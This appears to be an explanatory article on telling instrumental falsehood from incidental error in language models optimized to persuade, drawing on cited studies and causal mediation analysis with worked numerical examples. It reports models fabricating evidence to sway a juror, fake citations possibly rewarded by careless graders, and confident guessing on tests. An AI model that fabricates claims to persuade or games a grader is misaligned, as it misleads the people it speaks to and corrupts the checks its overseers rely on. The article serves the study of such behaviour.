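# Telling instrumental falsehood from incidental error in optimized language models

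## What does it mean for a model's error to serve its objective?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Before releasing one, developers usually train it further to hold a conversation, please its users, win a game or change people's minds. Several research groups have found that a model can make more false statements as it gets better at such a task. An *instrumental falsehood* is a false statement that helps bring about the outcome that the training optimized for. An *incidental error* is a false statement that accompanies the optimization without contributing to that outcome, for example because the model simply says more. If a model trained to persuade relies on instrumental falsehoods, removing them will make it less persuasive, and further training will tend to bring them back. If its false statements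 are incidental, a developer may be able to remove them without making the model less persuasive.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which UK adults discussed political issues with chatbots built to change their opinions. The researchers measured each person's agreement with a policy before and after the conversation. One training method moved opinions a further 2.32 percentage points and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. As the researchers note, falsehood could equally well be a cause of the extra persuasion or a by-product of it.

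Pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, fits the model to a huge body of text. *Post-training* is all the training that comes after. It can include supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own replies. In reinforcement learning, each reply receives a score called a *reward*, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Because human scoring is slow and expensive, developers often train a second model, a *reward model*, to predict the score.

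Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted shift. The optimization happened in this selection and left the chatbot itself unchanged. A reply's truth affected its score only to the extent that it changed the predicted shift.

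### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who calls the chatbot's falsehoods instrumental could mean any of four things.

In the simplest sense, an error serves a model's objective when the false statement improves the outcome, so that the listener's opinion moves further with it than without it. The definition above uses this sense, which concerns the effect on the listener, not the workings of the model. The alternative to the false statement must be specified, because an invented statistic might persuade better than silence but no better than a true statistic.

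A different claim is that training reinforced the falsehood *because* it raised the outcome. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to play the prosecutor in an existing set of games based on old London criminal trials, with another model as juror. The reward was the change in the juror's stated probability of conviction over three turns, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. This kind of reward applies to the whole conversation, so if four sound arguments and one invented witness together sway the juror, training makes all five more likely, even if the witness contributed nothing.

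Saying that an error serves a model's objective can also mean that the model produces the false statement because of its effect. On this reading, something in the model currently tracks what the statement will do to the listener, and the model would stop producing the statement if the expected effect disappeared. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) distinguishes policies (rules for choosing outputs) that work this way from behaviour that merely misleads. If a person has told the model to deceive, the paper attributes the deceptive objective to that person, unless the model itself selects misleading behaviour for its expected effect.

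Finally, it can mean that the model represents the statement as false, either in its internal states or in its answer to a neutral question.

The four come apart, as some invented cases show.

| Case | Raises the outcome? | Reinforced because it did? | Produced for its effect? | Represented as false? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot repeats a mistaken crime figure from its pretraining text, and the figure persuades | Yes | No | No | No |
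| Training strengthened a habit of inventing statistics because they persuaded; the model cannot tell them from real ones | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The same habit carries over to an audience that ignores statistics | No | Yes | No | No |
| The model picks a claim that it classifies as false, for its expected effect, and the listener shrugs | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| An operator orders the model to state a claim that it classifies as false, and the claim persuades | Yes | No | No | Yes |

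So whether a false claim brings a benefit does not show whether it was a sincere mistake or a deliberate lie. The wording does not show this either. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that tells a user a supplement "has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety". The model could produce this same sentence for different reasons. It may lack the facts and generate something plausible. It may have mixed evidence but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective that the user's false belief would serve, such as keeping the user engaged.

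Which claim matters depends on who is asking. A regulator worried about misled voters will care most about whether the falsehood changes opinions, while a developer fixing the reward needs to know what training reinforced. For someone deciding whether to trust the model in other settings, the last two columns probably matter most.

### Where incidental errors come from

Models make false statements for many reasons that have nothing to do with persuading anyone.

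One reason longer answers contain more errors is that models run out of facts they know reliably. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at set lengths and checked each fact against Wikipedia and Google. At 100 words, 94.5% of the facts were correct, compared with 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at 500. To test whether early mistakes cause later ones, they falsified the opening sentence and let the model continue, but the rest of the biography was no less accurate. Long context did not reduce accuracy either. Accuracy fell more when the model stayed on one topic than when it covered several. They conclude that the model uses up its reliable knowledge and then turns to details it is less sure of.

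A persuasive chatbot that learns to pack in more claims could lose accuracy this way even if its false claims persuaded no one. But this may not explain the whole loss in the running example. The reward model added 1.15 checkable claims per conversation, in a study where the average was 5.6. Doubling the length of a biography lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, so on that pattern, about a fifth more claims would lower it by well under the 2.22 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. This comparison is only rough, because biographies are a poor stand-in for political argument.

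Training can also make a model worse at understanding its sources. In Wei and colleagues' courtroom experiment, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six over 100 training steps against a stubborn juror. The researchers then took fixed sets of these fabrications and asked versions of the model from different points in training whether each was a true fact about the case. Later versions accepted more of them as true. The model may therefore have invented some claims because it failed to recognize what the evidence contains. However, the test counted only fabricated claims, so a model that had become more likely to answer "true" to any claim would produce the same result.

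Models also make errors because of gaps and mistakes in what they learned. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists several causes. Some facts follow no pattern and appear only once in the pretraining text. If a fifth of all birthdays appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Models also copy errors from their training text and make mistakes on inputs unlike those they have seen. For instance, some models may get it wrong when asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, because that question may be rare in the training text.

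Errors can also come from chance. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the software usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Kalai and colleagues asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

An error from any of these origins may or may not serve the model's objective. A random error may happen to make a reply more persuasive. If a system drafts twelve replies and sends the most promising one, it may choose that reply because of the error.

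### Guessing on a graded test

Students bluff in exams when they don't know the answer, and Kalai and colleagues argue that language models guess for a similar reason. Most of the standard tests developers use to compare models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's best answer has probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none, so answering is better whenever *p* is above zero. For example, a model that guesses a birthday at random has a 1/365 chance of being right, so on average it scores higher than if it had abstained.

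Suppose instead that each wrong answer loses *L* points. Answering then earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) points on average, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 0.5, a penalty of 3 at 0.75 and a penalty of 9 at 0.9. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, but its formula gives 3.) By answering, a model with a 60% chance of being right gains 0.6 points on average when there is no penalty and 0.2 when the penalty is 1, but loses 0.6 when the penalty is 3.

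Is a wrong guess on the unpenalized test an instrumental falsehood? Guessing serves the score, and a high score can hide many errors. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2026) reports that on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini slightly outscored GPT-5-mini on accuracy although it got more than three quarters of its answers wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained more and made far fewer errors. But the falsity of a wrong guess adds nothing to the score, since a wrong answer scores the same as an abstention and one point less than a correct answer. Guessing raises the score only through the guesses that turn out right, and the false answers are a by-product.

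The 2026 paper also tried stating the scoring rule in the question. Four leading models of the time abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, so the scoring did affect how often they guessed, but they still guessed too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero and would have done better by abstaining every time. Under those rules, many of the same confident errors worked against the objective.

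Persuasion differs from the exam because the listener, unlike the examiner, usually doesn't have the answer key. A false claim can therefore score as well as a true one, and it might score better when the truth would weaken the speaker's case.

Fabricated citations fall somewhere between instrumental falsehood and incidental error. To a reader who does not check, a fake reference looks as good as a real one and better than none. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve models at different stages of post-training and found that fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Naboulsi also built an automatic judge that saw surface features of the citations but not whether the works existed. It preferred the post-trained answers 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. This shows that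 a careless grader would reward fabrication, but whether such grading caused it is, in Naboulsi's words, "possibly, but not proven". The reward explanation predicted that fabrication would increase most where the incentive to fabricate was greatest, and it did not. Models that follow an instruction to cite could also produce the same figures.

### Hallucination and deception in recent surveys

Researchers often call a plausible false output a *hallucination*, and many who write about AI deception have tried to distinguish the two without deciding whether a model has intentions. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) borrowed a functional definition from the study of animal signals, which defines deception by how a signal benefits the sender. The paper suggested that an AI system's benefit could be a lower loss or a higher reward, which training already tracks. *When Do Large Language Models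 Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) also leaves out intent. It treats deception as a misrepresentation that can bring about behaviour in the recipient, typically to the deceiver's benefit, and hallucination as producing incorrect information.

A model can also benefit from an error by luck, as when it invents a reference because it lacks a real one and the impressed user gives it a good rating. It would be odd to call the error deception on that ground alone. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, class such a case as an "incidentally beneficial" error and set three further criteria for deception. The false signal must become more likely as its usefulness to the sender grows. It must recur in similar contexts and strengthen over time, as a learned pattern would. It must also make a real difference to what the receiver believes and does, which controlled interventions can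 measure. They count a hallucination that meets all three criteria as deception, with no need to infer intent.

In terms of the four claims, these criteria concern whether the falsehood raises the outcome and whether training optimized for it. They don't cover whether the model represents the statement as false, although the survey's formal definition does require the receiver's belief to depart from the sender's own. Shi and colleagues set a stricter standard for strategic deception, requiring evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading the recipient as a way to advance it, and selects the output on that basis. They call misleading outputs without such evidence behavioural deception, a category that includes ordinary hallucination. Readers who agree on every fact about an invented citation can therefore still classify it differently, depending on which survey they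 follow.

Speech that is indifferent to truth can meet all three of Chen and colleagues' criteria, an objection that their own discussion of such speech, or "bullshit", comes close to. They hold that any benefit from bullshit is a coincidence, whereas deception reflects an optimized pattern. But training can optimize indifference to truth too. Suppose that specific, confident claims persuade people whether or not they are true, and that training therefore makes the chatbot produce more of them. The false ones will recur reliably, become more common as the reward for specific claims grows, and move listeners further than silence would. They will then meet the criteria, even though true claims of the same kind would have persuaded just as well. To rule this case out, the controlled intervention has to replace the false claim with a true one of the same kind. Deleting the false claim would not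 be enough, because that also removes the specific, confident assertion that persuaded people.

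## How is the gain from training divided between false claims and everything else?

A chatbot post-trained to persuade may make more claims, organize them better, sound warmer and state more falsehoods. *Causal mediation analysis* estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through one intermediate variable, the *mediator*. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, borrow an example from farming. Soil fumigants raise oat yields, and researchers want to know whether they do so by killing eelworms. With a persuasive chatbot, the treatment is the post-training, the outcome is how far the listener's opinion moves, and the mediator is the false claims. The part of the gain that passes through the false claims is the *indirect effect*. The rest, including any that comes from the warmer tone or better organization,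 is the *direct effect*.

### Defining the effects

Let T be 1 if a listener talks to the trained model and 0 if they talk to the untrained one. Let M be 1 if the conversation contains a false claim and 0 otherwise, and let Y be the change in the listener's opinion. Each listener has only one conversation, but the definitions also use *potential outcomes*, the outcomes that would have occurred under other conditions. Y(t, m) is the opinion change if someone set T to t and M to m. M(t) is the value M would take under model t if no one set it.

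Y(1, M(1)) is the outcome when the listener talks to the trained model and it makes the false claims it normally would. Y(1, M(0)) is the outcome if the listener talked to the trained model but it made a false claim only where the untrained model would have made one. With E as the average over listeners, the main effects are as follows.

| Effect | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))] | The whole gain from training |
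| Natural direct effect | E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))] | The gain if training changed everything except the false claims |
| Natural indirect effect | E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))] | What the trained model would lose if its false claims went back to their untrained level |
| Controlled direct effect at m | E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)] | The gain from training if M had the same value m in every conversation |

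Adding the two natural effects cancels E[Y(1, M(0))] and leaves the total effect. Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser (2012) use this convention in *Semiparametric Theory for Causal Mediation Analysis*.

The natural direct effect goes back to Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, and some statisticians still call it the "pure" direct effect. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gave the natural effects their current name and explained their use. He imagines a drug that causes headaches, so patients who take it also take more aspirin, which may itself change how well the drug works. The manufacturer is considering removing the side effect and wants to know whether the drug would still work. This requires knowing how well the drug would work if each patient took as much aspirin as they would have without the drug, which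 is the natural direct effect. Giving everyone the same dose of aspirin would not answer the question, because people also take aspirin for other reasons and in different amounts. A developer who wants to keep a chatbot's new persuasiveness but return its fabrication to the old level needs to know the same kind of effect.

Nobody can observe Y(1, M(0)) in a conversation where M(0) and M(1) differ, because it combines the trained model with something the untrained model would have done in the same conversation. Robins and Greenland showed that randomly assigning the treatment is not enough to separate direct from indirect effects without further assumptions. If the treatment and the mediator interact, even randomly assigning both is not enough. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, report that some critics consider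 the natural direct effect unscientific for this reason. They are less critical themselves, and show that the effect can match the result of a real experiment if researchers specify extra variables that someone could, at least in principle, set separately. For a chatbot, that could mean a version of the training that teaches everything else but leaves fabrication alone.

### A worked example

Suppose the average opinion changes, in points, are these:

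| | No false claim | False claim | Probability of a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 6 | 7 | 0.2 |
| Trained model | 9 | 11 | 0.6 |

Suppose also that there is no confounding, meaning that nothing else, such as how persuadable the listener is, affects both the chance of a false claim and the opinion change. (Real conversations may well violate this. The formal version of the assumption is *sequential ignorability*.)

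The untrained model then moves opinions by 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 7 = 6.2 points on average, and the trained model by 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 11 = 10.2 points. The total effect is 4.0 points.

The natural direct effect is the gain that would remain if the trained model kept its outcomes but had the untrained model's probability of a false claim. The average would then be 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 11 = 9.4 points, which is 3.2 more than the untrained model achieves. The remaining 0.8 points, from 9.4 to 10.2, are the natural indirect effect, so a fifth of the gain comes from the increase in false claims.

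The controlled direct effect depends on the value at which M is fixed. Training adds 9 − 6 = 3 points if no conversation contains a false claim, and 11 − 7 = 4 if every conversation contains one. The two figures differ because a false claim adds 1 point when the untrained model makes it but 2 when the trained model does. Statisticians call this an *interaction* between training and the mediator. Perhaps training taught the model to introduce false claims at a better moment.

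Pearl shows that the natural direct effect is an average of the controlled direct effects, weighted by how often each value of M occurs without training. Here that is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.2. The two kinds of effect can differ much more than this. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect on this patient, who would not take aspirin without the drug. But it does have a controlled direct effect if a doctor gives the patient aspirin whether or not the patient gets the drug.

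The controlled direct effect at M = 0 is the useful one for a regulator considering a ban on all false claims. Under such a ban, the trained model would move opinions by 9 points and the untrained one by 6, so the gain from training would fall from 4 points to 3. This 1-point drop is larger than the indirect effect of 0.8 because the ban also removes the false claims that the untrained model would have made anyway, and training had made those more persuasive too. The controlled direct effect is also easier to estimate. Robins and Greenland note that a trial that randomizes both the treatment and the control of the mediator can show how much of the effect controlling the mediator would prevent, even when the trial cannot separate direct from indirect effects.

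### Why the indirect effect can also be 0.4

Pearl's own formula for the natural indirect effect gives a different number. He keeps the *untrained* model and changes only how often it makes false claims: E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]. If the untrained model made false claims as often as the trained one, it would move opinions by 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 7 = 6.6 points, 0.4 more than its usual 6.2. The difference is small because a false claim adds 1 point in the untrained model, rather than the 2 it adds in the trained one.

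Both numbers are correct, and the difference is easier to see with the gain split into four parts. *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* (2024) describes a four-way split of this kind for clinical researchers. Applied to the example, it gives:

| Part of the gain | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| What training adds when there are no false claims | 9 − 6 | 3.0 |
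| What training adds to the false claims that the untrained model would make anyway | 0.2 × 1 | 0.2 |
| The additional false claims, at their untrained persuasiveness | 0.4 × 1 | 0.4 |
| What training adds to the persuasiveness of those additional false claims | 0.4 × 1 | 0.4 |

The last part arises only if training both increases the number of false claims and makes each one more persuasive. The 0.8 figure includes this part in the indirect effect, while Pearl's 0.4 leaves it out.

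In *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, Pearl (2014) calls the larger figure the part of the effect "owed to" mediation and the smaller one the part "explained by" it. His example is an invented school programme that raises exam success by 46 percentage points, partly by getting students to do more homework. About 30% of the improvement would disappear if the programme left homework unchanged. But the extra homework alone would produce only about 8% of it, because homework helps much more when students are in the programme.

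The 0.8 comes from defining the indirect effect as whatever remains after subtracting the direct effect from the total. Pearl objects to this definition because the result adds no new information and does not describe the same change, from untreated to treated, as the other effects do. His objection to the terminology is fair, but a developer still needs the 0.8 to know how much persuasion a trained chatbot would lose by fabricating less. The 0.4 is how much persuasion the untrained model would gain if fabricating more were the only change.

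### Replacing a false claim or deleting it

All of this assumes that "no false claim" describes a single condition. Imai and colleagues state explicitly that their notation treats the outcome as depending on the mediator's value and not on how that value came about. But a conversation can lack a false claim because the chatbot made a true claim instead, or because it made no claim at all. These two cases could have different outcomes, so there may be no single Y(1, 0).

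Suppose an untrained model makes 10 claims in a conversation, 1 of them false, and a trained model makes 20, 4 of them false. Suppose also that each claim, true or false, moves the listener by 0.3 points.

| | Claims | False claims | Opinion change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 10 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Trained model | 20 | 4 | 6.0 |
| Trained model with true claims in place of the false ones | 20 | 0 | 6.0 |
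| Trained model without the false claims | 16 | 0 | 4.8 |

If we compare each false claim with a true one in its place (the *replacement comparison*), the trained model's false claims contribute nothing. If we compare each with no claim at all (the *deletion comparison*), they contribute 1.2 points. The untrained model already got 0.3 points from its one false claim, so by the deletion comparison the increase in false claims accounts for 0.9 points of the 3-point gain from training.

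So the falsity of these claims doesn't make them more persuasive, because true claims would have worked just as well. But making claims up may still help the model persuade. If the model knows only 16 true things that support its case, it can reach 20 claims only by making up 4. Training that rewards persuasion would then favour making them up. Zhao and colleagues found that a model becomes less accurate as it uses up its reliable knowledge, which suggests that chatbots could run short of true claims.

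How much persuasiveness the chatbot would lose therefore depends on the remedy. It would lose none if a search tool found four more true claims, but 1.2 points if a filter deleted whatever it could not verify. If the search tool found only two and the filter deleted the other two false claims, the chatbot would lose 0.6 points.

True and false claims may not be equally persuasive. If a true claim adds *a* points of persuasion and a false one adds *b*, deleting a false claim lowers persuasion by *b* and replacing it with a true one lowers it by *b* − *a*. Suppose *a* is 0.3. If a false claim adds 0.5, perhaps because the model can invent one to suit the listener, deletion lowers persuasion by 0.5 and replacement lowers it by 0.2, which is the contribution of falsity itself. If a false claim adds only 0.1 because listeners are suspicious, deletion lowers persuasion by 0.1, but replacement raises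 it by 0.2.

The result also depends on which true claim replaces the false one. Suppose a chatbot arguing for longer prison sentences invents a statistic that burglary has doubled. If burglary has actually fallen, substituting the correct figure would damage the argument, and *a* would be negative. But a true and equally specific statistic about reoffending might support the argument just as well as the invented one. Substituting the correct figure measures what the chatbot gains by misstating that particular fact, while substituting a different true statistic, if a suitable one exists, comes closer to measuring what it gains from falsity in general.

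### The product of coefficients

Long before most researchers used potential outcomes, many psychologists and social scientists estimated indirect effects by multiplying two regression coefficients. As Imai and colleagues explain, this is a special case of the general definitions. If M is now the number of false claims, the method assumes two straight-line relationships:

M = *m*₀ + αT + error

Y = *y*₀ + βT + γM + error

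Here α is the number of false claims that training adds, γ is the opinion change that each one adds, and *m*₀ and *y*₀ are constants. The indirect effect is αγ, the direct effect is β, and the total effect is β + αγ. The controlled and natural direct effects are then the same, and so is the indirect effect whether one measures it in the trained or the untrained model. The product αγ is a causal effect only if there is no confounding.

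In the example with 20 claims, training adds three false claims, so α = 3. The value of γ depends on what else the researcher holds constant. If the number of *true* claims stays the same (the deletion comparison), one more false claim means one more claim overall, so γ is 0.3 and the indirect effect is 0.9. If the *total* number of claims stays the same (the replacement comparison), one more false claim means one fewer true claim, so γ and the indirect effect are both 0. Two researchers who choose different control variables could therefore report different indirect effects from the same conversations without either making a mistake.

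The linear formula also allows a rough check on the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which one training method raised persuasion by 2.32 points and lowered accuracy by 2.22 points. If the lost accuracy accounted for the whole gain, each percentage point of accuracy lost would have added about 1.05 points of persuasion. At that rate, lowering accuracy by another 10 points would add more than 10 points of persuasion, over four times the gain from training. That rate seems too steep to be likely, but the lost accuracy could still account for part of the gain.

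When training and false claims interact, a single product of coefficients no longer gives the indirect effect. Imai and colleagues add a term κTM to the second equation, which lets a false claim have a different effect in the trained model. The indirect effect is then αγ in the untrained model and α(γ + κ) in the trained one. In the first worked example, α is 0.4 and both γ and κ are 1, so the indirect effects are 0.4 and 0.8, as found earlier.

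A researcher who left out the interaction would get neither number. With half the listeners assigned to each model, the regression would estimate a single γ of 1.6 and an indirect effect of 0.64. With nine tenths of the listeners assigned to the trained model, the estimated indirect effect would rise to about 0.77, although neither chatbot had changed. A single γ also cannot describe a curved relationship. For example, a listener might accept one invented statistic but become suspicious after the fifth.

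### When false claims reduce the gain

An indirect effect can be negative even when the total effect is positive. Pearl (2001) discusses a well-known example in which a birth-control pill is suspected of directly causing blood clots. The pill also lowers the risk of clots indirectly, because it prevents pregnancy, which causes clots too.

The same could happen with a chatbot. Suppose training again raises the probability of a false claim from 0.2 to 0.6, but a false claim now lowers the opinion change by 2 points in either model, because it makes listeners distrust the rest. The indirect effect is 0.4 × (−2) = −0.8. If better arguments and a better tone add 4.8 points, the total effect is 4.0, as in the first example. Someone who saw only that training had increased both persuasion and falsehood could not tell the two cases apart. But returning false claims to their untrained level would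 lower the trained model's opinion change by 0.8 points in the first example and raise it by 0.8 in this one.

Training could produce a result like this, since a reward for the whole conversation reinforces everything in it. The direct and indirect effects can even cancel completely. Tests for mediation once commonly began by checking whether the treatment had any total effect, but Imai and colleagues point out that this step is unnecessary, since an indirect effect can exist when the total is zero. A chatbot whose training made it no more persuasive could therefore still be relying on false claims to offset something else that the training had made worse.

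Averages over listeners can also hide effects that cancel. Suppose a chatbot's false claim adds 2 points for the half of listeners who believe it and subtracts 2 points for the half who notice the error. The average indirect effect is zero, even though the claim changed every listener's opinion and misled half of them.

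## What must be assumed when the false claims were not assigned at random?

In the worked examples, simple arithmetic was enough to divide the gain from training because nothing affected both the false claims and the opinion change. In real conversations, researchers can randomize which chatbot a person talks to, but the number of false claims still depends on the topic, the listener and the course of the conversation, which may also affect how much the person's opinion changes. Dividing the gain therefore requires an assumption about how the false claims arose.

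### Sequential ignorability

Let X stand for whatever the researchers measured before the conversation, such as the topic and the listener's initial opinion. Imai and colleagues assume two things, for all values of t, t′ and m:

1. {Y(t′, m), M(t)} ⊥ T | X
2. Y(t′, m) ⊥ M(t) | T = t, X

The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the bar means "among people with the same". The first line is true if, among people with the same X, which model each person met was effectively random. The second is true if, among people with the same X who met the same model, which of them heard false claims was also effectively random. Both models, and every value of M, must also have some chance of occurring at each X. If a model always fabricates on some topic, it has no conversations on that topic without false claims to use for comparison.

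Under these assumptions, the indirect effect in model t is

Σₓ P(X = x) Σₘ E[Y | T = t, M = m, X = x] × {P(M = m | T = 1, X = x) − P(M = m | T = 0, X = x)}

Researchers can observe every term in the formula. Within each group x, they take the average opinion change at each value of M, multiply it by how much training changed the probability of that value, and add up the results. They then average over the groups. With a single group and a yes-or-no mediator, the formula gives (0.6 − 0.2) × (11 − 9) = 0.8 for the trained model in the first worked example, as before.

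Randomly assigning the model justifies the first line but not the second. It makes the two groups of listeners alike, but conversations within a group can still differ. Among people who talked to the trained model, those who heard five false claims may differ in many ways from those who heard none.

Randomizing the false claims as well would reveal the controlled direct effect, but not necessarily the natural effects, as Robins and Greenland showed. Estimating the natural effects also requires a listener's response to one model to be independent of what the other model would have said to the same listener. Pearl calls this independence "cross-world" and points out that no experimental design can create it, because nobody can go back and test the same person with the other model instead. It therefore has to hold naturally in the population.

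Sequential ignorability is sufficient for estimating the natural effects, but Pearl considers it stricter than necessary. Weaker conditions can sometimes suffice, such as those that allow researchers to adjust for one set of covariates for the link between mediator and outcome and another for the link between treatment and mediator. Imai, Keele and colleagues replied in *Comment on Pearl* that the weaker conditions are equivalent to sequential ignorability when the treatment is randomized. They doubted that researchers running observational studies often know the causal structure well enough to use the weaker conditions. They advised adjusting for all the pre-treatment covariates and checking how the estimate changes under other plausible structures. In *Reply to Commentary by Imai, Keele, Tingley, and Yamamoto*, Pearl (2014) accepted most of this but rejected the suggestion that irrelevant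 covariates do no harm. Adjusting for the wrong variable can create confounding, and he thinks researchers need a causal diagram to tell which variables are safe.

This dispute matters little for an experiment that randomizes the chatbot, because both sides must assume the false claims were as good as randomly assigned, given what the researchers measured. It would matter more for data from everyday use, where people choose their own chatbots.

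### How persuasive conversations break the assumption

A chatbot probably makes more errors on obscure topics, and people may also hold weaker opinions about them. Suppose false claims have no effect on opinions. The chatbot makes one in 80% of conversations on obscure topics, where opinions move by 8 points, and in 20% of conversations on familiar topics, where they move by 4. If half the conversations are of each kind, those with a false claim average 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.2 points and those without one average 4.8. Someone who simply compared the two averages would wrongly attribute the 2.4-point difference to the false claims. Comparing only conversations on the same topic removes this difference.

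That remedy requires measuring the confounder. In his reply, Pearl gives an example, M = T + L and Y = L, in which an unmeasured variable L affects both the mediator M and the outcome Y. Let T be training, M the number of false claims, and Y the shift in a listener's opinion. We could then read L as how readily the listener goes along with the chatbot, which draws out more false claims and shifts the listener's opinion further. Neither training nor the false claims affect opinion here. But the equations imply that Y = M − T, so a regression of Y on M and T would estimate that each false claim adds 1 point and that training directly subtracts 1. Since training adds one false claim, the analysis would give an indirect effect of 1 and a direct effect of −1, when both are zero.

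A listener's replies also shape what the chatbot says next. Someone who asks for evidence may get more statistics, some of them invented, and people who ask may be easier or harder to persuade than people who don't. In a long conversation, the listener may change their mind before the later false claims appear. Those claims could then be a result of the persuasion, for instance because an interested listener kept the conversation going.

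Most awkwardly, training changes many things at once. In the earlier example, it raised the number of claims from 10 to 20, adding 3 false claims and 7 true ones, and increased opinion change by 3 points. A comparison across the models therefore attributes 1.0 point to each extra false claim. But every claim in this example adds 0.3 points, whether true or false, so the comparison wrongly attributes the effect of the 7 extra true claims to the 3 false ones.

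Comparing conversations with the same model does not solve this. If exactly a fifth of the trained model's claims are false in every conversation, each additional false claim comes with four true ones, and the five claims together add 1.5 points.

Adjusting for *claim count*, the total number of checkable claims, gives the replacement comparison and lowers the estimate from 1.0 to the correct answer, 0. The adjustment only works if conversations with equal counts contain different numbers of false claims. Because it compares only conversations with the same total, it also leaves out any benefit the model gets from inventing claims when it has run out of true ones.

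However, training changes more than the number of claims. If the model's invented statistics are also more specific or stated more confidently than its true ones, a comparison at equal claim counts will still attribute the effect of specificity or confidence to falsity.

### When training affects the confounder

Sequential ignorability allows adjustment only for variables that the treatment did not affect. Training doubled the claim count, so adjusting for it also breaks this rule. So does adjusting for a listener's replies, which depend on the chatbot the listener is talking to.

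Ignoring such a variable leaves the confounding in place, but measuring and adjusting for it is not generally enough either. Suppose half of all listeners ask for evidence, whichever model they talk to. The untrained model makes a false claim to everyone who asks and to nobody else. A false claim from the trained model moves listeners who have asked for evidence by 4 points and has no effect on the others. To find the natural indirect effect, we need to know what would happen if the trained model made false claims to exactly the people who would have heard them from the untrained model.

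If the same people would ask either model for evidence, the false claims reach exactly the people they can influence and add 0.5 × 4 = 2 points on average. But perhaps training reverses who asks, because the new style satisfies the curious and irritates everyone else. The false claims would then reach only people they cannot influence, and add nothing. Because nobody talks to both models, the experiment would produce the same data in either case, and even a perfect record of who asked for evidence could not show whether the false claims add 2 points or 0.

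According to Pearl, the natural effects cannot be estimated without further assumptions whenever the treatment affects a variable that in turn affects both the mediator and the outcome, even if researchers have measured that variable. The controlled direct effect requires fewer assumptions. *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015*, a systematic review of epidemiological studies, lists four kinds of confounding that matter for mediation. To estimate the controlled direct effect, researchers need to deal with only two of them, those between treatment and outcome and between mediator and outcome.

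Linear models are an exception. If every relationship is a straight line with the same slope for everyone, and researchers can estimate all the slopes, they can recover the natural effects even when training affects a confounder. This is why adjusting for claim count gave the right answer above, where every claim was worth 0.3 points to every listener. Imai and colleagues point out that the exception disappears if the slopes may differ from person to person. The interaction between treatment and mediator causes the difficulty. If training makes false claims more persuasive, and more so for some listeners than others, researchers again cannot recover the average indirect effect.

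### Interventional effects

One response is to estimate *interventional effects* instead of natural effects. Natural effects are defined by giving each listener the false claims that the other model would have made to that listener. Interventional effects instead use a random draw from the false claims that the other model makes to people with the same X. If G(t) is such a draw from model t, the interventional indirect effect is E[Y(1, G(1))] − E[Y(1, G(0))], and the direct effect is E[Y(1, G(0))] − E[Y(0, G(0))]. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* explains that these effects are defined by shifting the whole distribution of the mediator and do not depend on each person's own value.

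In the example about asking for evidence, a random draw would give half the listeners a false claim regardless of whether they ask. A quarter of all listeners would both ask and hear a false claim, so the false claims would add 0.25 × 4 = 1 point. Researchers can calculate this figure from the data, and it is the same whether or not training changes who asks. But it differs from the natural effect, which would be either 2 or 0.

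Another drawback of interventional effects, noted in *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022), is that the direct and indirect parts do not add up to the ordinary total effect. Their sum is E[Y(1, G(1))] − E[Y(0, G(0))], in which even the trained model's own false claims go to listeners at random. If the trained model is good at choosing whom to mislead, the sum misses some of its persuasiveness.

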